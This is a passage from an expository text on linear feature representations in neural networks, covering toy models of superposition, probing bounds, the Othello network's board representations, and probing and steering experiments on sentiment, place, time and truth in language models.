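*x′* = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*Wx* + *b*)

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Column *i* of *W* is the direction for feature *i*, and *W*ᵀ is *W* with its rows and columns exchanged, so the network reads each feature along the direction used to store it. The entries of *W*ᵀ*W* are the dot products between the directions. If the directions are all perpendicular and have length one, each feature affects only its own output. Training minimises the squared differences between *x* and *x′*, with more weight on the more important features.

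For example, three features in two dimensions can have directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The dot product of any two is −1/2. We set *b* to zero.

| Feature strengths | Hidden activations | Readings | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 0.4, 0 | (0.8, 0.35) | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
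| 1, 1, 1 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only the first feature is present, the other two readings are −0.5 instead of zero. The ReLU sets both to zero, so the network rebuilds the input perfectly. When two features are present, each lowers the other's reading, and the weaker one can disappear. When all three are present at full strength, their vectors cancel, leaving the layer at zero.

Whether this arrangement is worthwhile depends on sparsity, the probability that a feature is absent from a given input. In the toy model, a feature that is present has a strength between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. If all three features are always present, the triangle has an average squared error of 0.5. It would be better to give two features perpendicular directions and always output the average for the third, which has an error of only 0.083. If each feature is instead absent 95%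 of the time, fewer than 1% of inputs contain more than one feature, and the triangle's error falls to about 0.001, compared with 0.016 for leaving out the third feature. Placing two features in opposite directions and the third at a right angle to them does about equally well.

The trained networks behaved accordingly. With five features of varying importance in two dimensions and no sparsity, they stored the two most important features on perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity, they stored four features as two pairs of opposites. At 90%, they stored all five in directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Neighbouring directions have a positive dot product of about 0.31, which a ReLU does not remove, so these networks learned slightly negative values of *b*, which pushed the small errors below zero. Networks without the ReLU never stored more features than they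 had dimensions, however sparse the features were.

Elhage and colleagues then trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 hidden dimensions. To measure how much room each feature gets, they divided the squared length of its vector by the sum of the squared dot products between its direction and every feature's vector, including its own. In the triangle, this is 1 / (1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3, as we would expect for three features that share two dimensions. The trained networks' values gathered around a few fractions:

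- 3/4 for a tetrahedron (four features in three dimensions)
- 2/3 for a triangle
- 1/2 for a pair of opposites
- 2/5 for a pentagon
- 3/8 for a square antiprism (eight features in three dimensions)

The groups lay in perpendicular subspaces, so features interfered only with other members of their own group. Elhage and colleagues thought this neat geometry was probably at least partly specific to the toy model. Making one feature more or less sparse than the others distorted the shapes and sometimes changed one shape into another.

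The arrangement also depended on which features occurred together. Networks tended to give perpendicular directions to features that often appeared together, or to put them side by side if there was no room. They gave opposite directions to features that never appeared together. Churchland took nearness in activation space as a sign of similar content, but in these networks the angle between two directions depended on how often the features coincided, and the features had no meanings to compare.

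In the networks described so far, nothing distinguishes the hidden units from other directions, but this changed when Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the hidden layer. With ten features and five units, every unit represented a single feature as long as features were present at least about half the time. When each feature was present no more than 4% of the time, each feature corresponded to a pair of units, and every unit took part in several features. At frequencies in between, some units represented one feature and others represented several. This bears on the old dispute between single units and whole patterns, because it shows that the same kind of network can use localist or distributed vehicles, depending on how sparse its features are.

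Networks could also compute with features in superposition, in at least one simple case. Elhage and colleagues trained networks to output the absolute value of each feature, which normally takes two hidden units per feature, one for positive values and one for negative. When features were sparse, a network could do this for more features than it had pairs of hidden units.

Elhage and colleagues stress that it is uncertain how much of this applies to language models. The toy model also can't test whether networks represent features linearly, because its hidden activations are *Wx* by design, so each feature has to contribute a vector in a fixed direction. The experiments do refute the objection that a layer could represent only as many features linearly as it has dimensions. They also suggest why so many units in real networks respond to unrelated things, and why researchers might need other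 tools, such as sparse autoencoders, to find features.

### Storing features and reading them

In the triangle, every feature has a direction, but the linear readings are wrong until the ReLU corrects them. Garg and colleagues treat this as a distinction between two hypotheses. Linear representation is the hypothesis that the activation vector is a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by the strength of its feature, and linear accessibility is the hypothesis that a linear probe can recover each strength to within a small error ε. Elhage and colleagues had suggested that linear representation leads to linear accessibility, since a unit in the next layer can "select" a feature that has its own direction.

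Better probes can reduce the errors in the triangle but can't eliminate them. If we shorten the probe vectors to two-thirds of their length, the readings when only the first feature is active become 2/3, −1/3 and −1/3, so the largest error falls from 1/2 to 1/3. No three linear probes on two units can do better. With more units, the errors can be much smaller, and Garg and colleagues ask how many units are enough.

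Let *m* be the number of features, *k* the largest number present in any one input, and *d* the number of units. Mathematicians already knew from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, that with a nonlinear decoder *d* needs to grow only like *k* log(*m*/*k*). The decoder recovers the features exactly by finding the list of feature strengths with the smallest total size that would produce the observed activations. For linear probes, Garg and colleagues prove that *d* proportional to *k*² log *m* is sufficient, and that *d* must be at least proportional to (*k*²/log *k*) log(*m*/*k*). The constants of proportionality depend on ε.

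The table evaluates these formulas with natural logarithms and leaves out the constants, so it shows how the requirements grow but not how large a real layer would have to be.

| Features | Present at once | Nonlinear decoder | Linear probes, necessary | Linear probes, sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10 | 115 | 500 | 1,380 |
| 1 million | 20 | 216 | 1,440 | 5,530 |
| 1 trillion | 10 | 253 | 1,100 | 2,760 |

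Doubling *k*, the number of features present at once, roughly doubles the layer width that a nonlinear decoder requires but quadruples the width sufficient for linear probes. Increasing the total number of features from a million to a trillion only doubles the width sufficient for linear probes. For a fixed *k*, the number of features that a layer can store in linearly readable form therefore grows exponentially with its width.

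The proof that *k*² log *m* units are sufficient also explains the square. Suppose each feature is read along its own direction and no two directions have a dot product above ε/*k*. At most *k* features are present, so their combined interference stays below ε. Random directions satisfy this condition if there are enough dimensions, and the number required grows with the square of *k*/ε, because halving the dot products takes four times as many dimensions.

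To prove that linear probes cannot work with far fewer units, Garg and colleagues consider the table of dot products between every probe vector and every feature's representation vector. With few units, this table has low rank, so a few of its rows determine the rest. A result by Noga Alon implies that such a table can't have ones on its diagonal and only tiny numbers elsewhere. Garg and colleagues apply this result to every large subset of the features to show that some probe must respond noticeably to at least 2*k* other features. At least *k* of these responses have the same sign, so an input with only *k* of the corresponding features produces an error larger than ε.

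Adding a bias and a nonlinearity such as the ReLU to each probe can remove small errors in particular cases, as in the triangle example, but does not substantially reduce the number of units required as *k* and *m* grow. Garg and colleagues prove nearly the same lower bound for features that are either present or absent, where the probe only has to put them on the correct side of a threshold.

The two hypotheses also assign different vectors to a feature, a representation vector and a probe vector. Suppose that "cat" has the representation vector (1, 0) and "happy" has (1, 1). These vectors are 45 degrees apart, but the probe (1, −1) gives 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy", and the probe (0, 1) gives 0 for "cat" and 1 for "happy". Interference depends on whether a probe is perpendicular to the other feature's representation vector. Garg and colleagues show that a feature's probe and representation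 vectors can be almost perpendicular. But the two vectors must nearly coincide if all the vectors have lengths close to one and the errors are small.

A researcher who finds a direction by probing can't assume that it is the right one to add when steering. Adding (1, 0) to the activations raises the reading for "cat" by 1 and leaves "happy" unchanged, whereas adding the probe vector (1, −1) raises "cat" by 2 and lowers "happy" by 1.

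A failed linear probe doesn't rule out linear representation, because the layer could hold the feature along a direction that only a nonlinear decoder can read. A successful probe doesn't establish linear representation either. If a layer stores a strength *z* as the pair (*z*, *z*²), the probe (1, 0) reads *z* exactly, but the activation vector changes direction as *z* grows. The representation becomes linear if we count *z*² as a second feature, which is why Elhage and colleagues note that whether a representation is linear depends on what we take the features to be.

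The theorems establish that suitable directions exist but do not show that training finds them. Garg and colleagues also point out that a next layer with *d*₂ units contains only *d*₂ linear probes. Even if a layer stores exponentially many features, each of which a single unit could extract, the next layer can extract only a small fraction of them separately.

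## The Othello network and the choice of concept, 2022 to 2023

The design of Elhage and colleagues' toy networks forced them to store features linearly. In *Emergent World Representations*, published the same year, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer to predict legal moves in the board game Othello and concluded that its representation of the board appeared to be "nonlinear in an essential way". A year later, other researchers found a linear representation in the same network by looking for a different property of the discs.

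### A network that predicts legal moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black or white discs on a board of 64 squares, four of which are occupied at the start. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times during a game, so it takes some computation to work out the state of the board from a list of moves.

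The network has eight layers and a residual stream of 512 numbers. Its only input is the list of moves so far, in which each move is a token for one of the 60 playable squares. The input doesn't specify the rules, the colours or which squares are neighbours. Li and colleagues trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on four-fifths of about 140,000 championship games. On new games, the first version's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time and the second's 5.17% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. To check whether the network had just memorised games, they chose one of the four possible opening moves, removed every game that began with it from the training data, and trained the network again. The error rate was still only 0.02%.

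### Probes for black and white

Li and colleagues then fitted probes that classified each square as black, white or empty from the activations of one layer. Their nonlinear probes had a hidden layer of ReLU units. The table shows the probes' accuracies, calculated from their error rates, for the version of the network trained on random games.

| Accuracy (%) after layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
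|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, untrained network | 73.3 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 72.0 | 71.7 | 71.5 | 71.3 | 71.1 |
| Linear, trained network | 78.1 | 79.5 | 79.6 | 79.4 | 78.9 | 78.4 | 77.8 | 76.9 |
| Nonlinear, untrained network | 74.5 | 74.6 | 74.5 | 74.2 | 74.0 | 73.8 | 73.8 | 73.6 |
| Nonlinear, trained network | 88.7 | 92.5 | 95.2 | 96.6 | 97.6 | 98.2 | 98.3 | 95.4 |

The linear probes did even worse than these figures suggest. About 53% of the squares were empty, and these are easy to identify because a square is occupied as soon as its token appears in the list. A probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of each disc at random would score 53 + 47/2 = 76.5%. The linear probes beat this by about three points at most. Pranjal Garg's *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) uses a stricter baseline. Predicting each disc's colour from the player who placed it, and ignoring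 every later change of colour, gets 80% of the squares right. In Garg's replication, the linear probe for black and white scored only 74%.

Two results suggest that the nonlinear probes succeeded because of what the network had learned, rather than through the probes' own computation alone, which is the worry behind control tasks. The same kind of probe did badly on the untrained network, and Li and colleagues showed that changing the activations the probe read changed the predicted moves. They chose a square, such as one with a white disc, and adjusted the activations in small steps until the nonlinear probe classified the disc as black. They repeated this at every layer from the fourth onwards. If the altered board allowed ten legal moves, for instance, they took the network's ten most probable predictions and counted the illegal moves among them plus the legal moves that were missing.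 The intervention reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12, and from 2.59 to 0.06 on boards that no legal game could produce.

The network therefore seemed to rely on a representation of the board that no linear probe could read. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda considered two explanations. Either the representation was nonlinear, or the network represented some simpler properties linearly and the nonlinear probe combined them to tell black from white. He had expected the second, but took the successful interventions as moderate evidence for the first.

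### Probes for mine and yours

Nanda found a clue in a single unit in layer 5. On odd-numbered moves, when black usually plays, the unit was active if square D1 was white and E2 was black. On even-numbered moves, it was active if D1 was black and E2 was white. In both cases, the player about to move holds E2 and the opponent holds D1. The two squares are on a diagonal with C0 (Nanda numbers the rows from 0), so if C0 is empty, the player can play there and flip the disc on D1. Because the rules are the same for both players, one such unit can work on every turn, whereas a network that detected black and white would need two units for the same pattern.

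In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) therefore trained linear probes on the same network to classify each square as "mine", "yours" or empty, where "mine" means that the disc belongs to the player about to move. They numbered the layers from 0.

| Layer | Black/white/empty, linear (%) | Black/white/empty, nonlinear (%) | Mine/yours/empty, linear (%) |
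|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.2 | 63.4 | 90.9 |
| 1 | 74.8 | 88.6 | 94.8 |
| 2 | 74.9 | 93.3 | 97.2 |
| 3 | 75.0 | 96.3 | 98.3 |
| 4 | 75.0 | 97.5 | 99.0 |
| 5 | 74.9 | 98.3 | 99.4 |
| 6 | 74.8 | 98.7 | 99.6 |
| 7 | 74.4 | 98.3 | 99.5 |

The columns may be misaligned by one layer. The black-and-white figures for layer 0 seem to have been taken before the network had combined any moves. Nanda and colleagues report that a linear probe at that point can separate empty from occupied squares only 76.8% of the time, so it couldn't correctly classify 90.9% of squares as empty, black or white. But shifting a column by one layer would not change the result. At every layer, the linear probes for ownership are about 20 points more accurate than those for colour, and slightly more accurate than the nonlinear ones. Garg confirms that this accuracy does not come only from remembering who placed each disc.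 That alone predicts 81% of the squares under the new labels, while the linear probe reached 99%, closing 92% of the remaining gap.

Nanda and colleagues also steered the network along these directions. To turn an opponent's disc into one of the player's own, they added the "mine" vector for that square to the residual stream. Average errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10, about as low as with Li and colleagues' gradual adjustment. Adding the "empty" vector to erase a disc reduced errors from 2.73 to 0.02. They had to add the vectors at several layers to change the predictions, perhaps because later layers could otherwise use unaltered information from earlier ones.

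*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) takes these interventions to show that the linear representation of the board "causally determines the model's outputs". The representation is certainly one cause, but there may be others. From around move 30, Nanda and colleagues could often read the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. When few empty squares remain, most of them are legal moves, so a simpler rule could be enough. Yet steering still reduced errors from 1.99 to 0.11 in the second half of the game, so the network may combine a shortcut with the full calculation.

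### Colour as an exclusive-or

A hypothetical layer with two units illustrates why the choice of labels mattered so much. The first unit holds ownership, *m*, which is 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. The second holds the turn, *t*, which is 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The disc's colour is the product *mt*, which is 1 for black and −1 for white.

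| Disc | Player to move | Ownership *m* | Turn *t* | Colour *mt* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| White | Black | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Black | White | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| White | White | 1 | −1 | −1 |

This relation is an exclusive-or, because a disc is white if exactly one of *m* and *t* is −1. No linear probe can compute it from these two units. A probe that computes *am* + *bt* + *c* would have to give a positive result for black discs, so *a* + *b* + *c* and −*a* − *b* + *c* would both be positive, and adding them shows that *c* is positive. It would also have to give a negative result for white discs, so *a* − *b* + *c* and −*a* + *b* + *c* would both be negative, and adding them shows that *c* is negative, which is a contradiction. For the same reason, a linear probe of the film-review layer cannot compute two of the 16 ways to group its reviews.

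A nonlinear probe needs only two ReLU units to distinguish black discs from white. The sum ReLU(*m* + *t*) + ReLU(−*m* − *t*) is 2 in both cases where the disc is black and 0 in both cases where it is white. Nanda suspected that the nonlinear probes in the first study had learned something like this.

Steering works the same way. Suppose we add (2, 0) to the activations for an opponent's disc. If black is about to move, this changes (−1, 1) to (1, 1), and a white disc becomes black. If white is about to move, it changes (−1, −1) to (1, −1), and a black disc becomes white. Adding the vector always makes the disc belong to the player about to move, so the colour change depends on whose turn it is.

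The example also explains why the original interventions worked. The turn is fixed at any given move, so changing a disc's colour also changes its owner. The interventions were good evidence that the network used a representation of the board, but they could not distinguish a representation of colour from one of ownership, so they could not show that the representation was nonlinear.

Neither colour nor ownership is mathematically simpler than the other. Ownership is also the product of colour and turn, so if a layer stored *those* two as directions, the probe for "mine" would fail and the probe for "black" would succeed. If a layer had directions for ownership, turn and their product *mt*, both probes would succeed. The failure of the colour probes therefore shows that this network has no direction that indicates colour throughout a game. On odd-numbered moves alone, a linear probe for black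 and white is nearly perfect. A probe trained on even-numbered moves is also very accurate, but its direction is almost exactly the reverse.

### A wrong guess about content

Suppose a black disc is on F5 in two positions, one with black about to move and the other with white. The readings along the direction for F5 are opposite in the two positions. If we are looking for colour, the layer should contain the same vehicle in both, so the readings don't fit. They do fit if we are looking for ownership, since the disc belongs to the player about to move in one position and to the opponent in the other. The activations are the same on either description, but our assumption about content determines which of them we expect to be alike, and therefore whether we count the representation as linear.

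We use a probe's labels only to search for the vehicle, but with the wrong labels we might never find it. A failed linear probe can mean that the network does not represent the property linearly, or that it represents a related property we haven't thought of.

Nanda and colleagues describe a less clear-cut case, in which a network that computes the gravitational force between two objects has a unit whose activation is the square of the distance between them. We could call this a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance. Newton's law uses the square, which favours the second description, but someone interested in how far apart the objects are might prefer the first. In Othello, the choice of ownership is not just a matter of convenience, because the rules and the later layers both favour it.

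Even a probe that classifies most of the board correctly may have the wrong content. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) discusses a finding by Keyon Vafa and colleagues about a network trained on championship games. Unlike the one trained on random games, this network could predict a move after one opening but not after another that led to the same board, so its predictions must depend on something besides the current board. Yet Li and colleagues' nonlinear probes correctly classified up to 90.6% of the squares in their own network trained on championship games.

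### Redefining the concept after a failure

If a failed probe may only show that we guessed the wrong content, the hypothesis might be impossible to refute. Every direction gives a reading for every input, so it linearly represents at least one property, that of producing a high reading along it. Someone who can redefine the feature after each failure will therefore always find one that works. Lee and colleagues raise this problem for the weak form of the hypothesis.

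The Othello relabelling was not an excuse of this kind. Ownership is a property that the rules of the game use, and we can state it without mentioning the network. A single change of labels worked for the whole board. Nanda got the idea from the behaviour of a unit, not from trying one set of labels after another until a probe succeeded. The new labels led to predictions that could have failed, such as the effect of adding the vectors. Nanda and colleagues also found that some of the transformer's attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, drew only on the player's own moves or only on the opponent's. These heads would have no obvious use in a network that tracked black and white.

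A prediction made before the result is known offers more protection. According to Nanda, Chris Olah, a co-author of *Toy Models of Superposition*, had predicted that the nonlinear probe's results came from an underlying linear representation. Martin Wattenberg, who took part in both Othello studies, had expected a genuinely nonlinear one. Olah's success is evidence for the hypothesis, but the prediction Nanda reports did not name the feature. If nobody had found a linear representation, defenders of the hypothesis could have replied that the search was not over.

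In a stricter test, researchers would name the property, the layer and the set of inputs before fitting a probe. Garg adds that they should decide in advance what simple information the probe has to beat. Testing the chosen labels on other networks also helps, because a label fitted to the peculiarities of one network is unlikely to work on another. The ownership labels have passed this test for networks of different sizes. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), linear representations of the board appear even in transformers with one layer and one attention head, and become stronger with depth. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that steering with these representations works at certain layers, and that the network seems to start using the board about halfway through its layers.

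Researchers can also take their categories from the rules of a game, which leaves less room to adjust them afterwards. Cao and colleagues divided illegal Othello moves into those on an occupied square, those that trap no disc, and those legal only for the other player. Linear probes on the network trained on random games could tell legal moves from illegal ones and distinguish the three kinds of violation. Cao and colleagues have not yet tested whether pushing the activations along these directions would make the network break the corresponding rule.

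## Truth, place, sentiment and relations: the language model evidence of 2023

Researchers could use the rules of Othello to identify properties a network might need to track, but they had no such guide for models trained on ordinary text. In 2023, several groups looked in these language models for directions representing properties as different as latitude and truth. Some of their experiments show only formation, meaning that a linear probe can read the property from the activations. Others also test use, meaning whether the model relies on the direction to produce its output.

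### Places and dates

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) gave language models the names of places, people, works and news events, such as "Caspian Sea" or "Carl Sagan". They recorded the residual stream at the last token of each name and fitted linear probes to predict latitude and longitude for places and a date for everything else. They tested the Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and six smaller Pythia models. They scored the probes by *R*², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. In all the models, *R*² rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off, and larger models did better.

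The table shows their results for the largest model. The nonlinear probes had a hidden layer of 256 ReLU units. The last two columns give the share of items that the probe places closer to an item's true position than it places the item itself. Random guessing would give 0.5.

| Data | Items | *R*², linear | *R*², nonlinear | Error | Error with a block held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | 0.911 | 0.926 | 0.071 | 0.164 (country) |
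| US places | 29,997 | 0.864 | 0.869 | 0.121 | 0.188 (state) |
| New York City places | 19,838 | 0.359 | 0.312 | 0.262 | 0.433 (borough) |
| Deaths of historical figures | 37,539 | 0.835 | 0.839 | 0.115 | 0.119 (century) |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.885 | 0.884 | 0.105 | 0.122 (decade) |
| News headlines | 28,389 | 0.746 | 0.739 | 0.182 | 0.200 (year) |

In the Othello network, nonlinear probes for colour were far more accurate than linear ones, a sign that the labels were wrong. Here the nonlinear probes improve on the linear ones by at most 0.015.

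However, a linear probe can also succeed if the model represents something simpler than position. Suppose a layer has one unit for France, one for Spain and one for Norway, and no information about where anything is. A probe with weights 46, 40 and 62 on these units predicts the latitude of each country's centre. These predictions will be quite good, but the information about latitude is in the probe's weights, which it learned from the labels.

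Gurnee and Tegmark tested this by leaving a country out of the probe's training data. If the layer had only country units, a probe trained without Norwegian places would give the Norway unit no weight, and would put those places at the same default position as places in any other omitted country. The actual probes did worse on omitted countries but much better than chance. They tended to put a country in the right direction from the others, but not in the right place. Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence that the models represent position, because a model could also have units for larger or overlapping regions, such as Scandinavia. The evidence is stronger for historical figures, where leaving out a century made almost no difference.

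These results concern whether the model forms the representations. To test whether it uses them, Gurnee and Tegmark looked for single units whose weights resembled the probes' directions. One such unit in Llama-2-7b had a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. They gave the model prompts that named a work and ended with "was written in 19", and fixed the unit's activation at different values. This changed the decade that the model predicted for all three works they show. The test is small, and it changes one unit rather than the direction that the probe found.

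Even if the models represent position, they may not use latitude and longitude as coordinates. Gurnee and Tegmark conjectured that a model represents a place as a weighted sum of nearby reference points, at several scales. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) reuses their data on US places and on works released between 1950 and 2020. It fits flexible curves to find which functions of the date, not only the date itself, are linearly readable in Llama 2-7b. The date could be one of several readable functions, and later layers may rely on a different one.

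### Removing sentiment

The film-review layer had an invented direction for a favourable verdict. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, looked for a real one in GPT-2 small and two Pythia models. They wrote short reviews from a template, with either positive or negative words in the gaps, and derived a direction from the activations in five ways:

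- the difference between the average activations for positive and negative adjectives
- the line between the centres of two clusters, which an algorithm found without labels
- the weights of a linear probe
- the direction in which the activations vary most
- distributed alignment search, which adjusts a direction until swapping activations along it has the largest effect on the output

In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the cosine similarity between any two of these directions was between 0.73 and 0.99, while their similarity to a random direction was at most 0.024. The agreement between clusters and directions is expected here, because the adjectives were all clearly positive or clearly negative, with none in between.

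To test whether a model uses a direction, Tigges and colleagues swapped the readings of a positive and a negative review along it and left everything else unchanged. In the film-review layer, the review of the accomplished film has activations (8, −1) and a verdict reading of 4, while the review of the tedious film has a verdict reading of 1. To give the first review the second's reading, we subtract 3 × (0.6, 0.8), which leaves (6.2, −3.4). The verdict reading is now 1, but the reading for formal style is still 7, so any change in the output must be due to the verdict direction.

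In Pythia-1.4b, swapping activations along the direction found by distributed alignment search reversed the model's verdict on every template review, including reviews with adjectives not used in the search. On phrases from real film reviews, the same direction reversed 53.5% of verdicts, compared with 12% to 17% for the other four directions and 0.6% for a random one. Directions that look similar can therefore differ greatly in their effects. The search has an advantage in this comparison because it optimises for changes in the output. Tigges and colleagues warn that it may also overfit or push activations to unusual values.

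They also removed the direction by setting the sentiment reading to its neutral value at every token and layer. They tested this on the real reviews with a comma that Pythia-2.8b had classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%, and it fell to 62%. Since guessing would give 50%, the model lost 38 of its 50 points above chance. Removing random directions changed accuracy by less than 1%. This shows more directly than a probe can that the model uses the direction, though the remaining 12 points above chance suggest that it also gets the answer in some other way.

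Removing the direction only at commas lowered accuracy by 18 points, although commas have no sentiment of their own. Tigges and colleagues found the same effect in short stories. In one example, John loves parties and Mark hates them, and the model has to predict how John feels about an invitation. Changing what later tokens receive from the phrases before the commas reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 38%, and changing only what they receive from the commas reduced it by 37%. The model seems to store a summary of each phrase at the punctuation mark that ends it. We therefore need both a direction and a position in the text to locate the vehicle.

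The number of directions is less clear. Tigges and colleagues also found a direction for emotional words, whether positive or negative. If *x* is this direction and *y* runs from negative to positive, then *x* + *y* is a direction for positive words and *x* − *y* is one for negative words. We could start from either pair and derive the other, so the experiments can't show whether there is one sentiment direction with two ends or two separate directions. Smolensky had the same freedom in choosing among patterns.

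### Steering with a pair of prompts

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, needed only two prompts to make a steering vector. They ran a model on "Love" and on "Hate", recorded the residual stream at one layer in each case, and subtracted the second from the first. They then multiplied the difference by a constant *c* and added it to the activations near the start of a new prompt:

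*h* → *h* + *c*(*h*₊ − *h*₋)

When the prompt was "I hate you because", the unsteered GPT-2-XL continued with an insult and the steered one with a declaration of love. Turner and colleagues showed the best of three attempts for examples like this, but they also ran larger tests. A vector for weddings, added at the best layer, made more than 90% of GPT-2-XL's continuations mention something wedding-related, up from about 2%. It had almost no effect on the model's answers to factual questions.

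Sentiment was harder to control. Turner and colleagues had another model, OPT, continue film reviews with the opposite verdict. Steering raised its success rate from 17.5% to 43.2% on positive reviews and from 44.5% to 56.4% on negative ones. It also made the text less fluent, raising perplexity (a measure of how improbable the text is according to another model) from about 9 to between 21 and 24.

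Turner and colleagues argue that steering is better evidence for linear features than probing, because steering shows that models use the information. Steering does show that later layers respond to the vector, but the difference between two prompts contains everything that distinguishes them, not just the intended property. The wedding vector came from the prompt "weddings" and a nearly blank one, so adding it may work much like inserting the word at the start of the text. Any model that can stay on a topic would then start to write about weddings, whether or not it has a single direction for them.

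If adding a vector produces loving text, the vector is sufficient for that output under those conditions, but the model might normally produce loving text in some other way. Removing a direction tests whether the model depends on it, so the fall in accuracy that Tigges and colleagues found when they removed one is stronger evidence about normal processing.

### What a truth probe tracks

Several groups had trained probes to tell from a model's activations whether a statement was true. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), the philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann objected that some of these probes failed in simple cases, such as statements containing "not". They also argued that even a successful probe might be tracking a property that usually goes with truth, such as being widely believed or easy to verify.

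Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, tried to answer such worries with simpler data. They wrote statements about the locations of cities, the meanings of Spanish words and the sizes of numbers, along with negated versions such as "The city of Paris is not in France". To find where Llama-2-13b might represent truth, they prompted the model to label "The city of Chicago is in Canada" as true or false. They then replaced its activations, one token and layer at a time, with those for the true sentence "The city of Toronto is in Canada". Some of the replacements that pushed the answer towards "true" were over the sentence's last word and full stop, so they looked there for a direction representing truth.

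True and false statements separated clearly within each set, but the direction that separated them sometimes differed between sets. In the early layers of Llama-2-13b, the direction for statements about cities was roughly opposite to the direction for their negations. The two were perpendicular in the middle layers and aligned in later ones. Marks and Tegmark suggested that the model might represent a second feature, such as whether the things in a sentence are closely associated. The following table shows how this would work, with 1 for yes and −1 for no.

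| Statement | True | Associated |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1 | 1 |
| Paris is in Japan | −1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | 1 |
| Paris is not in Japan | 1 | −1 |

Suppose the two columns are readings along perpendicular directions. The first two statements, one true and one false, differ by (2, 2), so a probe based on them alone uses the direction (1, 1). Its reading is 0 for both negated statements, so it can't tell them apart. If association has twice the effect on the activations, the direction becomes (1, 2). The probe's reading is then 3 for "Paris is not in France", now at (−1, 2), and −3 for "Paris is not in Japan", at (1, −2), so it gets both wrong. If association has half the effect, the probe gets both right. As association weakens relative to truth, the directions for plain and negated statements go from nearly opposite to perpendicular to nearly aligned, as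 they did across the layers of Llama-2-13b.

The example also suggests using all four statements as a remedy. The true ones then average (1, 0) and the false ones (−1, 0), so association cancels out and the direction for truth remains. In the experiments, training on statements together with their opposites improved accuracy on other sets.

In *Truth is Universal* (2024), Lennart Bürger and colleagues later reported, similarly, that true and false statements separate in a two-dimensional subspace. One direction in it indicates truth in general, and the other indicates truth with the sign reversed for negated statements. The second direction matches the association column in the table above, which is truth multiplied by 1 for plain statements and by −1 for negated ones. We therefore can't tell from these four statements whether a model represents association or a version of truth that flips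 with negation. Either way, a single direction is enough to read truth. The second dimension explains why a probe trained only on plain statements fails to find that direction.

Another possible correlate of truth is the probability of the text, since true sentences are often more probable than false ones. For statements about Spanish words, the correlation between truth and the probability that Llama-2-70b assigned was 0.95. For the negated versions it was −0.89, because a likely ending can make a negated statement false, as "France" does after "The city of Paris is not in". Marks and Tegmark also trained probes on non-factual text that ended in either a likely or an unlikely word. These probes did well where truth and probability were positively correlated and worse than chance where the correlation was negative. Probes for truth transferred much better. For example, those trained only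 on comparisons of numbers were over 95% accurate on Spanish words in the two larger models. The models therefore represent something about truth in addition to how probable a sentence is.

The tests of whether the model uses a direction are harder to interpret. Marks and Tegmark added a direction to the activations for false statements about Spanish words, or subtracted it for true ones, and checked how the model then labelled them. In the table, an effect of 0 means no change, and 1 means that the model labelled false statements as true with the confidence it normally has for true ones, or the reverse.

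| Data for the direction | Method | 13b, false to true | 13b, true to false | 70b, false to true | 70b, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | linear probe | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | difference of averages | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negations | difference of averages | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Likely and unlikely text | linear probe | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
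| Likely and unlikely text | difference of averages | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The method made a large difference in the 13B model, although the probes classified these statements about equally well. A feature's probe vector can differ from its representation vector, as in the "cat" and "happy" example, and the difference between the averages is closer to the representation vector.

The last row is more troubling for the claim about truth. A direction derived from non-factual text predicts poorly whether statements are true, yet it had 70% of the full effect on false statements. Marks and Tegmark could not fully explain this, but noted that the interventions used only plain statements about Spanish words, for which truth and probability almost coincide. Making such a statement more probable to the model may be enough to make the model label it true. The original Othello interventions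 similarly failed to separate colour from ownership. Repeating the intervention on negated statements could separate truth from probability.

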